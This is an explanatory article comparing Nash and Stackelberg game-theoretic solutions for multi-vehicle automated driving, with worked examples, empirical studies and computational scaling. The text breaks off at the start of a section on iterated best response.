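# Stackelberg and Nash Solutions for Multi-Vehicle Driving Games, and Why Leader-Follower Models Become Intractable as Vehicles Are Added

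## Driving as a game, and the two rules for solving it

Automated vehicles plan their motion a few seconds at a time. At a merge, a roundabout or an intersection without signals, each vehicle's best plan depends on what its neighbours do, and vice versa. Game theory is the mathematics of such interdependent decisions. Traffic researchers have used it to model drivers since at least the 1990s, and more recently to control cars. Each vehicle is a player that tries to minimise its own cost, and a solution is a combination of choices consistent with every player trying to do so.

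Researchers mostly use one of two rules to decide which combination of drivers' choices counts as a solution. A Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, treats all drivers as choosing at once. A Stackelberg, or leader-follower, solution, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, has some drivers commit first and others respond. With two cars and a short list of possible accelerations, both take little computation. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, ran both kinds of controller on a laptop, and 95% of decisions took less than 6.6 microseconds. Adding vehicles increases the computation for both kinds of game, especially leader-follower games. A driving planner usually has a fraction of a second to decide, and a problem is tractable if a computer can still solve it in that time as vehicles are added.

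### What goes wrong when other cars are just obstacles

A car on an on-ramp that is about to end has to merge into a lane of dense traffic. Many planners first predict where the other cars will go, then search for a path around them. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, object that this approach treats human drivers as "unalterable moving obstacles". That does little harm in light traffic, but in dense traffic the predicted cars can fill every gap, so the planner finds no safe path and the car stops at the end of the ramp. Roboticists call this the "frozen robot" problem.

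A human driver in the same spot edges towards the lane, and the driver behind often slows down. The gap opens because the merging car has started to move over, so a prediction made before that car had a plan cannot include the gap.

Some planners overcorrect by assuming that the human will take the automated car's future path as fixed and adapt to it. Fisac and colleagues point out that this only swaps the roles, because the human can now respond to the car but not influence it, and must observe or guess a path that exists only in the car's computer. They report that this can make the automated car undesirably aggressive. A review, *Autonomous vehicles in mixed-autonomy traffic* (2024), sorts planners by whether they treat other vehicles as moving obstacles, as rational followers or as actors with mutual influence. Treating them as followers gives a Stackelberg game with the automated car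 as leader, while treating the influence as mutual gives a simultaneous game.

### Players, state, controls and cost

A player is one vehicle, or any other road user that makes its own decisions, and $N$ is the number of players. The controller that Kataria and colleagues tested makes a convenient specimen because it is so small. Two one-tenth-scale cars approach an intersection along fixed straight paths, so each has only its speed to manage. The state of car $i$ consists of its remaining distance to the centre, $d_i$, and its speed, $v_i$. The joint state is the list of all the players' states together. The control $u_i$ is the car's acceleration, and the state changes in steps of $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds:

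$$v_i(t+1) = \max(v_i(t) + u_i(t)\,\Delta t,\ 0), \qquad d_i(t+1) = d_i(t) - v_i(t+1)\,\Delta t.$$

The maximum with zero keeps a braking car from rolling backwards. The horizon, meaning how far ahead the planner looks, is 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. The controller holds each candidate acceleration constant over that time, so each player chooses just one number from a finite list. Larger planners choose a sequence of accelerations and steering angles instead, which makes $u_i$ a long vector but does not change the structure of the game.

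Each car's cost is a weighted sum of three terms added up over the horizon:

$$J_i = \theta_1 J_{\text{speed},i} + \theta_2 J_{\text{effort},i} + \theta_3 J_{\text{collision},i}.$$

The speed term squares the relative gap between actual and desired speed, and the effort term squares the acceleration. The collision term is $\tanh(\beta(d_{\text{safe}} - \text{distance})) + 1$, which stays near 0 while the cars are far apart, equals 1 at the safety distance and climbs towards 2 as they get closer. The parameter $\beta$ sets how abrupt the climb is. Only the collision term depends on what the other car does, so without it each car could minimise its cost alone and there would be no game to solve.

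In general, player $i$'s cost is a function of every player's choices, $J_i(u_1, \dots, u_N)$. Some authors instead maximise a reward or utility, as Lin and Tian (2025) do in their survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*. This only reverses the inequalities.

### Best response, Nash and Stackelberg

Write $u_{-i}$ for the choices of everyone except player $i$. Player $i$'s best response is the choice that minimises its cost while those other choices stay fixed:

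$$BR_i(u_{-i}) = \arg\min_{u_i} J_i(u_i, u_{-i}).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is already making a best response to the rest, so that no player can lower its cost by changing its own choice alone:

$$J_i(u_i^*, u_{-i}^*) \le J_i(u_i, u_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every } u_i \text{ and every player } i.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but Cruz (1975) notes in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games* that two or more players might still gain by leaving the equilibrium together. The concept therefore suits situations where nobody can guarantee cooperation.

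For a Stackelberg equilibrium, take one leader $L$ and one follower $F$. The follower's response function $r_F$ is the rule that gives its best response to every choice the leader might make. The leader minimises its own cost with that rule already built in:

$$u_L^* = \arg\min_{u_L} J_L(u_L, r_F(u_L)), \qquad u_F^* = r_F(u_L^*).$$

Since $r_F$ is itself the result of a minimisation, the leader faces a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem with another one among its constraints.

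The two definitions also differ in what the players must know. In Cruz's account of the Nash case, every player knows everyone's cost function. In the Stackelberg case, the leader must know the follower's cost function, but the follower does not have to know the leader's because it only needs to see what the leader has committed to.

Most of the computational difficulty in leader-follower games comes from the term $r_F(u_L)$. To check a candidate Nash equilibrium, one tests whether each player could do better by changing its own move while the others' moves stay fixed. In the leader's problem, the follower's move changes whenever the leader's does, so the leader has to know how the follower would respond even to moves the leader ends up not making. Cruz noted that the leader must choose a point on the follower's reaction curve, and that this complicated constraint makes the Stackelberg solution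 harder to compute than the Nash solution.

### Go or yield

In a simplified version of the merge, cars 1 and 2 are heading for the same stretch of road, and each can go or yield. The table gives the cost to car 1, then the cost to car 2.

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | 10, 10 | 1, 3 |
| **Car 1 yields** | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

If both cars go, they have a near miss at best. If only one goes, the one that yields loses a little time. If both yield, both lose time and the conflict remains.

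Suppose car 1 goes and car 2 yields. Car 1's cost is 1, and would be 4 if it yielded too. Car 2's cost is 3, and would be 10 if it went. Neither car can lower its cost by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The reverse, with car 2 going and car 1 yielding, is also an equilibrium by symmetry. Mutual yielding is not, because either car could cut its cost from 4 to 1 by going.

The third equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player picks its move at random with chosen probabilities. Let car 2 go with probability $p$. Car 1's expected cost is then $10p + (1-p) = 1 + 9p$ if it goes and $3p + 4(1-p) = 4 - p$ if it yields. Car 1 will randomise only if the two are equal, which happens at $p = 0.3$, and the same calculation applies to car 2. Each car's expected cost is 3.7, with both going 9% of the time and both yielding 49% of the time. This is worse for each car than always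 yielding while the other goes, which has a cost of 3. Nobody would want an automated car to settle a merge at random, but the mixed equilibrium is somewhat plausible as a description of a population of human drivers who cannot tell what the others will do.

So the simultaneous game has three solutions, and the Nash definition does not determine which one to use. Kataria and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their symmetric simulation, where both cars started from rest and both yielded, avoiding a collision but leaving the right of way unresolved. When one car instead started at 0.4 metres per second, a passing order appeared. Their costs are more detailed than the table's, so mutual yielding may have been a true equilibrium there. Alternatively, each car may have solved the game correctly but picked a different solution. Their search keeps the first of several equally good combinations,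 so two identical programs facing mirror-image situations could each select the one in which their own car yields.

Suppose car 1 leads. If it goes, car 2's best response is to yield (a cost of 3 rather than 10), and car 1's cost is 1. If it yields, car 2's best response is to go (a cost of 1 rather than 4), and car 1's cost is 3. Car 1 therefore goes and car 2 yields. The order of play removes the ambiguity and gives the leader the better outcome here, although moving first is not an advantage in every game. The solution also depends on both cars agreeing about who leads, and on a real road they may not.

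### When the follower is indifferent

The formula for the leader took for granted that the follower has exactly one best response. If it has several, they may differ a great deal for the leader, and the definition needs a convention. Under the strong convention the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Under the weak convention the leader guards against the worst of the tied responses:

$$\text{strong: } \min_{u_L} \min_{u_F \in BR_F(u_L)} J_L(u_L, u_F), \qquad \text{weak: } \min_{u_L} \max_{u_F \in BR_F(u_L)} J_L(u_L, u_F).$$

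Changing one number in the table shows how the choice of convention can change the leader's decision. Suppose the follower, car 2, has a cost of 3 instead of 10 when both cars go. If car 1 goes, car 2's cost is then 3 whether it goes or yields. Under the strong convention, car 1 assumes car 2 will yield, so it expects a cost of 1 and goes. Under the weak convention, car 1 assumes car 2 will go, which would give car 1 a cost of 10, so it yields and accepts a cost of 3.

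Kataria and colleagues adopt the strong convention in their definition, but their pseudocode keeps the first tied action the search reaches, regardless of which car it favors. Basar and Olsder (1980), in *Team-Optimal Closed-Loop Stackelberg Strategies in Hierarchical Control Problems*, more cautiously define the leader's strategy by the worst case over the follower's tied reactions. Exact ties will be rare when the costs come from simulated trajectories, but when two actions are nearly tied, a small error in the leader's estimate of the follower's cost can completely change the predicted response.

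### More than two players

Adding a third car to a Nash game adds a third player whose inequality must hold. In a Stackelberg game it also raises the question of where the newcomer stands in the order of play, the sequence in which players commit. One arrangement has a single leader and several followers who all respond to it. At the other extreme is a chain, in which every player has its own level: the first leads all the others, the second leads all but the first, and so on down. For three cars the chain reads, from the bottom up,

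$$r_3(u_1,u_2) = \arg\min_{u_3} J_3(u_1,u_2,u_3),$$

$$r_2(u_1) = \arg\min_{u_2} J_2(u_1,u_2,r_3(u_1,u_2)),$$

$$u_1^* = \arg\min_{u_1} J_1\big(u_1,\ r_2(u_1),\ r_3(u_1,r_2(u_1))\big).$$

Car 2 follows car 1 and leads car 3, so its response function contains car 3's, and car 1's problem contains both. With more than two levels, the problem is multilevel rather than bilevel.

Driving papers often call such games hierarchical, but the word has several meanings. In a leader-follower game, the hierarchy is the order in which players commit to their actions. In the title of the paper by Fisac and colleagues, it refers to time scale. A strategic planner solves a game several seconds long with simplified vehicle dynamics, then passes its result to a tactical planner that works out the next second or less in detail. The strategic game is also a Stackelberg game, so their planner is hierarchical in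 both senses. Elsewhere, the word can mean a ranking of the surrounding vehicles by how much they matter to the plan.

### Plans, rules and replanning

Because a manoeuvre unfolds over time, a player can commit to either an open-loop or a feedback strategy. An open-loop strategy fixes all future controls from the starting state, such as braking gently for one second and then holding speed. A feedback strategy is a rule that chooses each control from the state at that moment, such as accelerating if the gap ahead exceeds eight metres and otherwise holding speed. Cruz, who also calls feedback "closed-loop", stresses that the two generally lead to different costs for the players even when the game is otherwise the same, because the players act on different information.

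If a player using a feedback Nash strategy stops halfway and solves the rest of the game again, it gets the remainder of its original strategy. This is generally not true for a Stackelberg leader. For example, a leading car may plan to accelerate hard late in the merge because the other car will brake early if it expects this. Once the other car has braked, the acceleration has only drawbacks for the leader, which would drop it if free to replan.

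Cruz's remedy, known in control theory as the feedback Stackelberg solution, makes the leader commit to one step at a time. It works backwards from the end of the horizon. At each step and in each state, the leader picks a control knowing that the follower will respond to it, and both account for the remaining steps, which are played the same way. Cruz wanted to reserve the name "Stackelberg equilibrium" for this version, but driving papers use it more loosely. The strategic planner of Fisac and colleagues solves a game of this type with the automated car leading. In their experiments, the human doesn't always find the best response, but picks an action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value to the human, so poor responses are less likely but still possible.

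Most planners use a receding horizon. They plan a few seconds ahead, carry out the first step, then plan again from the new state. Even an open-loop planner can then react to surprises, because each new plan starts from where the cars actually are. But a leader that replans many times a second commits only to its next step. Cruz warned that such a leader may never carry out the later parts of its strategy, and that its choices may fluctuate.

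### Where the two ideas came from

The leader-follower idea is the older of the two. Basar and Olsder trace it to von Stackelberg's 1934 work on economic competition, a static setting in which no state changes over time.

*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proves that an equilibrium exists in any game where each player has a finite set of moves and may choose among them at random. Nash says that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. The set of combinations countering any given one is convex, and the relation is preserved under limits, so a fixed-point theorem by Shizuo Kakutani guarantees that some combination counters itself. A longer paper, *Non-Cooperative Games*, followed in 1951. A driving game with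 a finite list of accelerations therefore always has at least one equilibrium, though possibly only a mixed one, in which at least one driver chooses at random. To guarantee an equilibrium without randomization, a designer needs extra structure, such as the potential games that Kataria and colleagues use, where one shared function tracks every player's incentives.

Control theorists applied both the Nash and Stackelberg solutions to systems whose state changes over time. Basar and Olsder credit Chen and Cruz (1972) and Simaan and Cruz (1973) with doing this for the Stackelberg solution. The applications had little to do with traffic. Cruz's survey mentions an arms race between two nations, modelled with Nash strategies. It also mentions a government setting economic policy for a private sector that reacts to it, for which he thought the Stackelberg solution was a better fit.

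For road manoeuvres, the simultaneous model came first. Kita (1999), in *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, noted that earlier studies of merging looked only at how through traffic affects the merging car, although drivers in the through lane often move over to let it in. He modelled the pair as a two-person game in which each car takes its best action while forecasting the other's, and compared the model with videotaped traffic. In *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, Kita describes a game with mixed strategies, like the third equilibrium above. Ji and Levinson, in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, credit Kita with bringing game theory to lane changing. Their own model keeps the two-by-two form, in which one car changes lanes or stays and the other gives way or does not.

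Leader-follower thinking reached road research at about the same time, through work on safety. In *A Game Theoretical Approach to Road Safety*, Pedersen (2001) examined whether safer roads make people careless. Two road users each choose how much care to take, and Pedersen compared the case where they choose simultaneously with the case where they choose in turn. Yoo (2012) modeled driving itself as a leader-follower game and simulated highway drivers with different dispositions. The game already had three players, and the simulations went up to five vehicles.

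## How behaviour differs when one driver commits first

Two planners with the same cars, road and cost functions can still produce different driving if one computes a Nash equilibrium and the other a Stackelberg equilibrium. In the go-or-yield merge, making car 1 the leader only determined which of several Nash equilibria the cars would play. When drivers choose from a continuous range of speeds or positions, the leader often chooses one that it would not choose in any Nash equilibrium. This generally helps a leader with one follower, but it can leave the leader of a chain of followers worse off.

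### With one follower, the leader can fall back on Nash

Take any Nash equilibrium $(u_L^N, u_F^N)$ of a two-player game, and suppose the follower has exactly one best response to each choice the leader might make. In the equilibrium, $u_F^N$ is a best response to $u_L^N$. As there is only one, $r_F(u_L^N) = u_F^N$. A leader that commits to its Nash choice therefore gets its Nash cost. It could also commit to anything else, so its best commitment costs it no more than that:

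$$J_L(u_L^*, r_F(u_L^*)) \le J_L(u_L^N, r_F(u_L^N)) = J_L(u_L^N, u_F^N).$$

This holds for every such equilibrium, including the one the leader likes best. The follower has no similar guarantee.

The tied version of the go-or-yield table shows why the follower's response has to be unique. Car 1 going and car 2 yielding is still a Nash equilibrium, with a cost of 1 for car 1. But if car 1 leads and guards against the worst of car 2's tied responses, it accepts a cost of 3.

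The result also covers only equilibria without randomisation. In a race, the car behind might pick a side to overtake on while the car in front tries to block that side. If the car behind has to commit first, the car in front blocks it every time. If both choose at random at the same moment, the car behind gets past half the time.

### Two cars sharing a gap

Suppose two cars want to move into the same gap, which has length 1. Car $i$ claims a share $x_i$, and its gain (the negative of its cost) is that share times the space left over:

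$$g_i = x_i\,(1 - x_1 - x_2).$$

A large share is worth little if the cars end up bumper to bumper.

If car 2 claims $x_2$, car 1 gains most by claiming half of what remains, $x_1 = (1 - x_2)/2$. The same rule holds for car 2, and both rules are satisfied only when each car claims 1/3. That is the Nash equilibrium, and each car gains 1/9.

If car 1 leads, its driver knows that car 2 will claim half of whatever space is left, so car 1's gain is $x_1(1 - x_1)/2$, which is highest at $x_1 = 1/2$. Car 2 then claims 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 stays empty. Car 1 gains 1/8, slightly more than under Nash, while car 2 gains 1/16, just over half its Nash gain. The cars also end up closer together, with 1/4 of the space empty instead of 1/3.

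Once car 2 has settled for 1/4, car 1's best response is to cut its claim from 1/2 to 3/8, which would raise its gain from 1/8 to 9/64. But if car 2 expected that cut, it would claim 5/16. Car 1 would then want 11/32, and so on until both were back at 1/3. The leader's advantage therefore depends on its being unable to change its claim, or at least on car 2 believing that it can't. A car that moves first but can still adjust is playing a game closer to the simultaneous one.

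Li, Sojoudi and colleagues (2024), in *The Computation of Approximate Feedback Stackelberg Equilibria*, use the same algebra to show that a Nash solution can be a poor substitute for a Stackelberg one. Their players are two firms choosing how much to produce, and a quantity $K$ that depends on the market replaces the gap of length 1. Each firm produces $K/3$ under Nash. If one leads, it produces $K/2$ and the other produces $K/4$. The leader's two choices differ by $K/6$, so the distance between the solutions grows without limit as $K$ grows. This result is weaker than it sounds, because measuring the driving gap in millimetres instead of metres would have the same effect, and the leader always produces one and a half times its Nash amount. Still, the example rules out any fixed limit on the absolute error from using one solution in place of the other.

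### A longer chain can hurt its first car

With $N$ drivers choosing at once, each claims $1/(N+1)$ of the gap and gains $1/(N+1)^2$. When they commit one after another, the last driver claims half of the space $R$ left by the others. The driver before that knows the remaining space will be halved, so chooses a claim $x$ to maximise $x(R-x)/2$, where $R$ is now the space available to that driver. The best claim is again half. The same argument applies to every earlier driver, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The space left at the end is $1/2^N$, and the first driver gains $1/2^{N+1}$.

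The table compares these gains with a third arrangement, in which one car leads and all the others respond simultaneously. The leader again takes 1/2, but the others take equal shares of the rest and leave more of it empty, so the leader gains $1/(4N)$.

| Cars | Nash, each car | Chain, first car | Chain, last car | Single leader, others at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
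| 3 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/25 | 1/32 | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/1024 | 1/20 |

The first car in the chain gains exactly as much as it would under Nash when there are three cars, but less when there are four. The two-player proof fails because the first car can no longer get its Nash gain by committing to its Nash share. If it claims 1/5 in the four-car game, the other three play a chain among themselves and claim 2/5, 1/5 and 1/10 instead of 1/5 each, which leaves only 1/10 empty. The first car then gains 1/50, half its Nash gain of 1/25. Its best option is to claim 1/2, which gains it 1/32.

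The trouble comes from the cars in the middle, which use their own lead over the cars behind them and crowd the gap. In this game, a single leader keeps its advantage no matter how many cars there are. More generally, the two-player proof also applies to a single leader with several followers if the followers have only one equilibrium among themselves for each choice the leader might make.

### When the leader can ignore collisions

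In the gap game, crowding lowers both cars' gains, so both have a reason to avoid it. Many planners instead make each car's cost depend only on its own motion and treat collision avoidance as a constraint that all the cars share. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2019) point out in *ALGAMES*, which presents a fast solver for Nash equilibria, that an open-loop Stackelberg game then becomes trivial.

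The leader fixes its whole path first, and the follower then minimises its own cost while keeping clear of that path. Since the follower will satisfy the collision constraint whenever it can, the leader only has to leave it some way to avoid a crash. The leader otherwise drives as if the road were empty. Le Cleac'h and colleagues illustrate this with a slow leader that cuts in front of a fast follower. They note that the leader has the right of way in any situation, which can make it overly aggressive or the follower overly passive.

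They preferred Nash equilibria for this reason, and report, without giving measurements, that the behaviour looked more natural when they solved for open-loop strategies. But the bad outcome can also be a Nash equilibrium. If the slow car takes its favourite path and the fast car brakes behind it, the slow car has nothing to gain by changing, and the fast car has no better way to avoid a collision. If the solver of Le Cleac'h and colleagues tends to find solutions in which the cars share the work of avoiding collisions more evenly, this is probably because it gives all players the same weights on the collision constraints, which favours some equilibria over others.

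A designer can also avoid the problem by raising the leader's own cost as it gets close to another car, as in the intersection game of Kataria and colleagues. The leader then has a reason to keep its distance.

### Committing one step at a time

Feedback strategies weaken the leader's position even if the cost functions stay the same. For example, suppose the leader needs two steps to change lanes, and a fast car is coming up from behind in the target lane. An open-loop leader commits to both steps at once, so the fast car has to brake during the first step to avoid a crash in the second. A feedback leader commits only to the first step and chooses the second after seeing where both cars are.

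If the fast car keeps its speed, the gap may have closed by then, and the leader's best move will be to return to its own lane. The fast car therefore has a reason not to brake, and the leader has a reason not to start the manoeuvre unless the gap is large enough. One car still moves first within each step, but each now influences what the other does later. Le Cleac'h and colleagues accept that the feedback Stackelberg planner of Fisac and colleagues seems to capture this kind of interaction, but object to how much computation it requires.

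Most planners replan many times a second, but solving the easier open-loop game each time can be a poor approximation of feedback play, as the second counterexample of Li, Sojoudi and colleagues shows. In the feedback solution of their game, the leader moves towards the origin and the follower comes after it. When the leader instead solves an open-loop game at every step and carries out only the first move, it stays where it started and waits for the follower to approach. Nothing disturbs the players along the way, so the difference comes entirely from what the leader assumes about its ability to commit.

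The likely explanation is that an open-loop leader can plan to stand still for the whole horizon and leave the travelling to the follower. That plan looks best again each time the leader replans. Faster replanning would not fix this, because every new plan rests on the same mistaken assumption that the leader can bind its own later decisions. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues also note that feedback strategies have an advantage in merging because they remain optimal from wherever the cars end up, even if something pushes the cars off their expected paths.

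### Four vehicles and four orders of play

In *Efficiently Solving Mixed-Hierarchy Games with Quasi-Policy Approximations*, Khan, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated the same merge under four orders of play. Vehicles 1, 2 and 4 form a convoy, and vehicle 3 joins from a curved ramp. The plans cover ten half-second steps. Every vehicle has costs for control effort, for straying from the lane centre or its desired speed, and for getting too close to other vehicles. Vehicle 1 also has a cost that encourages it to stay a set distance ahead of vehicle 3.

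| Order of play | Does vehicle 1 lead vehicle 3? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All four choose at once (Nash) | No | Vehicle 3 merges ahead of vehicle 1 |
| 1 leads 2, and 2 leads 4; vehicle 3 chooses simultaneously with the convoy | No | Vehicle 3 merges ahead of vehicle 1 |
| 1 leads 2 and 3, and 2 leads 4; vehicle 3 chooses simultaneously with 2 and 4 | Yes | Vehicle 3 merges behind vehicle 1 |
| Chain: 1, then 3, then 2, then 4 | Yes | Vehicle 3 merges behind vehicle 1 |

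The merging order depended only on whether vehicle 1 committed before vehicle 3. As the leader, vehicle 1 accelerated to stay in front, but when the two chose simultaneously, it drove more conservatively and let vehicle 3 in. Making vehicle 1 the leader of the rest of the convoy did not change this, nor did having vehicle 3 commit before vehicle 2. All four solutions kept the vehicles safely apart.

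Vehicle 1 kept its place in front despite the chain, whereas the first car's gain in the gap game shrank as the chain grew. But Khan and colleagues designed vehicle 1's costs to favour that place, and they tested one road layout with one set of costs. Their solver also finds local, approximate equilibria, so other solutions may exist for the same order of play. The experiment does show that a designer can reverse which vehicle goes first without changing any vehicle's costs.

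### The two solutions in lane changes

An older comparison, *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (Hang, Lv and colleagues, 2020), found that a car is more patient when it leads. Hang and colleagues simulated an automated car whose lane is about to end. It starts at 20 metres per second, 2 metres ahead of a car doing 15 metres per second in the next lane, and it leads in the Stackelberg version. They gave it an aggressive, normal or conservative style by changing the weights on safety, comfort and travel efficiency.

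The car waited longer as a leader than under the Nash solution in all three driving styles. The aggressive car decided to change lanes after 2.72 seconds as a leader, when the gap had grown to 16.5 metres, and after 2.24 seconds under Nash, when the gap had grown to 13.8 metres. With the normal style, the times were 5.36 and 5.04 seconds. The conservative car slowed down and let the other pass under both solutions, but its speed at the decision was 11 metres per second as a leader and 17 under Nash.

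Leading also lowered the automated car's costs. The safety, comfort and efficiency costs each fell by 20 to 22% for the normal style, and the safety cost fell by 45% for the aggressive style. This is roughly what we would expect from the two-player result, although Hang and colleagues measured costs over the whole drive and not in a single game. The other car was also simulated, so the test cannot show whether a human driver would accept following.

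Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2023), in *An Efficient Game-Theoretic Planner for Automated Lane Merging with Multi-Modal Behavior Understanding*, examined when the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide. In their game, the automated car chooses a gap and a sequence of lane decisions, and the surrounding traffic acts as a single second player that either asserts itself or yields. They assume that yielding leaves the traffic worse off than asserting, and that the automated car always does at least as well when the traffic yields.

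Suppose there is a Nash equilibrium in which the traffic yields. The automated car's action is then its best one against yielding traffic. By assumption, it could not do better against assertive traffic, so it already has its lowest cost anywhere in the table, and leading could not reduce that cost. If the automated car leads and commits to the same action, the traffic yields, so the equilibrium is also a Stackelberg solution.

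Zhang and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each of several assumptions about how likely the traffic was to assert itself, varying the automated car's starting position and speed. They found a Nash equilibrium without randomisation every time, and when there were several, they picked the one with the lowest total cost. This equilibrium always matched one of two Stackelberg solutions, with either the automated car or the traffic leading, so the leader in effect varied from case to case. The traffic yielded most often when the automated car always led, least often when the traffic always led, and at a rate in between under the Nash planner.

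This agreement is probably due largely to the coarse choices. When the traffic has only two options, a leader mostly selects among outcomes that are already equilibria, as in the go-or-yield table. In the gap game, where the cars can claim any share, the two solutions never coincide.

The planners did differ when Zhang and colleagues tested them in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. The cars in the target lane behaved selfishly. They predicted that the automated car would hold its speed and reacted only once it came close enough sideways. Three planners each made 200 attempts, at two traffic speeds: a Nash planner, a Stackelberg planner that always led, and EPSILON, an existing planner that picks the lowest-cost trajectory.

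| Planner | Collisions at about 5 m/s | Collisions at about 10 m/s | Time to merge at about 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1% | 5% | 6.92 s |
| Stackelberg, automated car leads | 6% | 11% | 6.90 s |
| EPSILON | 2% | 30% | 6.78 s |

In the faster traffic, the Stackelberg planner collided about twice as often as the Nash planner and saved almost no time. A likely reason is that it assumed the other cars would give way once it had committed, as the theoretical advantage of leading requires, but selfish cars often didn't.

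### What recorded human driving shows

Researchers disagree about which model suits a merge. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) lists lane merging among the situations that fit a Nash equilibrium, and recommends Stackelberg games when the order of commitment is clearer. Li, Sojoudi and colleagues give highway merging as an example of a more naturally Stackelberg game.

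Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, examined the timing of nearly 12,000 interactions between pairs of vehicles in six sets of recorded traffic. They looked for the moments when each vehicle's speed began to differ from what the road alone would explain, by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They called an interaction concurrent if all such changes by the two vehicles fell within 0.4 seconds, and sequential if one vehicle changed first.

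Depending on the dataset and the type of interaction, 34% to 59% of events were concurrent and 34% to 55% were sequential. In most of the rest, only one vehicle changed its speed. Among merges, concurrent events outnumbered sequential ones in five of the six datasets. The exception, a set of German highway recordings, had only 63 merges. When vehicles crossed paths at roundabouts, sequential events were more common than concurrent ones (53% versus 34%).

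Among the sequential events, the order was stable in at least 80% of cases for every dataset and type of interaction. This suggests that leader and follower roles are plausible for a good share of traffic, though an order that reversed once still counted as stable.

A vehicle that changes second is not necessarily responding to the first. Li, Nie and colleagues counted a response in 41% of the cases they could assess, averaged over the datasets. In the other 59%, the second vehicle had begun to change before the first one did. The calculation leaves out cases with no detectable response, so it does not measure how often drivers react to each other. About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is fast for a human reaction, so some of these drivers had probably anticipated the other's move, or both were reacting to the same thing.

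The timing of drivers' actions can't show whether they are playing a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium, as Li, Nie and colleagues acknowledge. Two drivers in a Nash equilibrium may act at different times, and a Stackelberg follower who sees the leader's intention early may slow down just as the leader moves over. Telling the models apart requires comparing the choices they predict with the choices people make.

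Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, made that kind of comparison at a busy urban intersection with traffic lights. They fitted 25 models to 43,765 decisions by 3,913 road users, focusing on left turns across traffic and right turns on red. Each second, they set up a new game for every turning vehicle, looking five seconds ahead. Each driver first chose a manoeuvre, such as turning or waiting, and then a trajectory for it. Sarkar and Czarnecki treated these games as simultaneous because neither driver knows what the other is about to do.

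Some of the models were versions of Nash equilibrium in which drivers make mistakes, but are less likely to make those that reduce their payoff more. The others were level-$k$ models, in which people reason only a limited number of steps about each other. A level-1 driver responds to someone who does not think strategically, a level-2 driver responds to a level-1 driver, and so on. A Nash model with errors in the choice of manoeuvre fit best. In this model, drivers consider one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre another vehicle might make, along with the most extreme trajectories. The models' performance also depended strongly on the situation.

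This is good evidence that a Nash equilibrium that allows for error can describe drivers at an intersection, but it doesn't count against Stackelberg models, because none of the 25 had a leader. Li, Nie and colleagues observe that most earlier studies used traffic recordings to tune or evaluate a model whose structure the researchers had already chosen. Their study measures the order of events without fitting either equilibrium. A direct test would fit both equilibria to the same drivers, with the same cost functions and the same allowance for mistakes, and compare how well they predict who goes first.

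## Computing a simultaneous solution for several vehicles

Checking whether a set of plans is a Nash equilibrium takes little computation, even with many vehicles. Finding one is harder, and how much computation each extra vehicle adds depends on whether the planner picks from a short list of actions or optimises whole trajectories.

### Choosing from a short list

Suppose each of $N$ vehicles has $m$ possible actions, such as five accelerations it could hold for the next two seconds. These can be combined freely, so there are $m^N$ joint actions. To test whether a joint action is a Nash equilibrium, the planner changes one vehicle's action at a time while keeping the others fixed. Each vehicle has $m-1$ alternatives, so the test takes at most $N(m-1)$ comparisons.

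| Vehicles | Joint actions with $m = 5$ | Comparisons to test one joint action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 8 |
| 4 | 625 | 16 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 24 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 32 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 40 |

In one possible candidate for four vehicles, vehicle 1 brakes, vehicles 2 and 3 hold their speed, and vehicle 4 accelerates. The planner tries the four other accelerations for vehicle 1 while keeping the other vehicles' accelerations fixed. If none of them lowers vehicle 1's cost, it repeats the check for vehicle 2, and so on. Sixteen comparisons are enough to determine whether the candidate is a Nash equilibrium.

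A simultaneous solution is hard to compute because there are so many candidates. An exhaustive search for ten vehicles could take up to 390 million comparisons, although most candidates fail the test early. The costs are easier to compute, because the collision cost is usually a sum over pairs of vehicles. Ten vehicles form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, so 1,125 stored numbers cover every interaction. But the planner still has to find a combination that suits all ten vehicles at once.

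Longer plans make the number of joint plans grow much faster as vehicles are added. A vehicle that chooses one of five accelerations at each of ten steps has $5^{10}$ plans, as many as the joint actions of ten vehicles that each choose once. Two vehicles with ten-step plans have about 95 trillion joint plans.

One way to reduce the computation is to sample a limited number of plans for each road user. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner that gives each of two road users up to 160 strategies. It searches the combinations with a particle swarm, a group of candidate solutions that move towards the best ones found so far. With 160 strategies each, or 25,600 combinations, the search took less than 50 milliseconds on average. A third road user with as many strategies would raise the number of combinations to about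 4.1 million.

### Taking turns to respond

Iterated best response avoids the long list by improving one vehicle's plan at a time:

1. Guess a plan for every vehicle.
2. Compute vehicle 1's best response while the other plans stay fixed.
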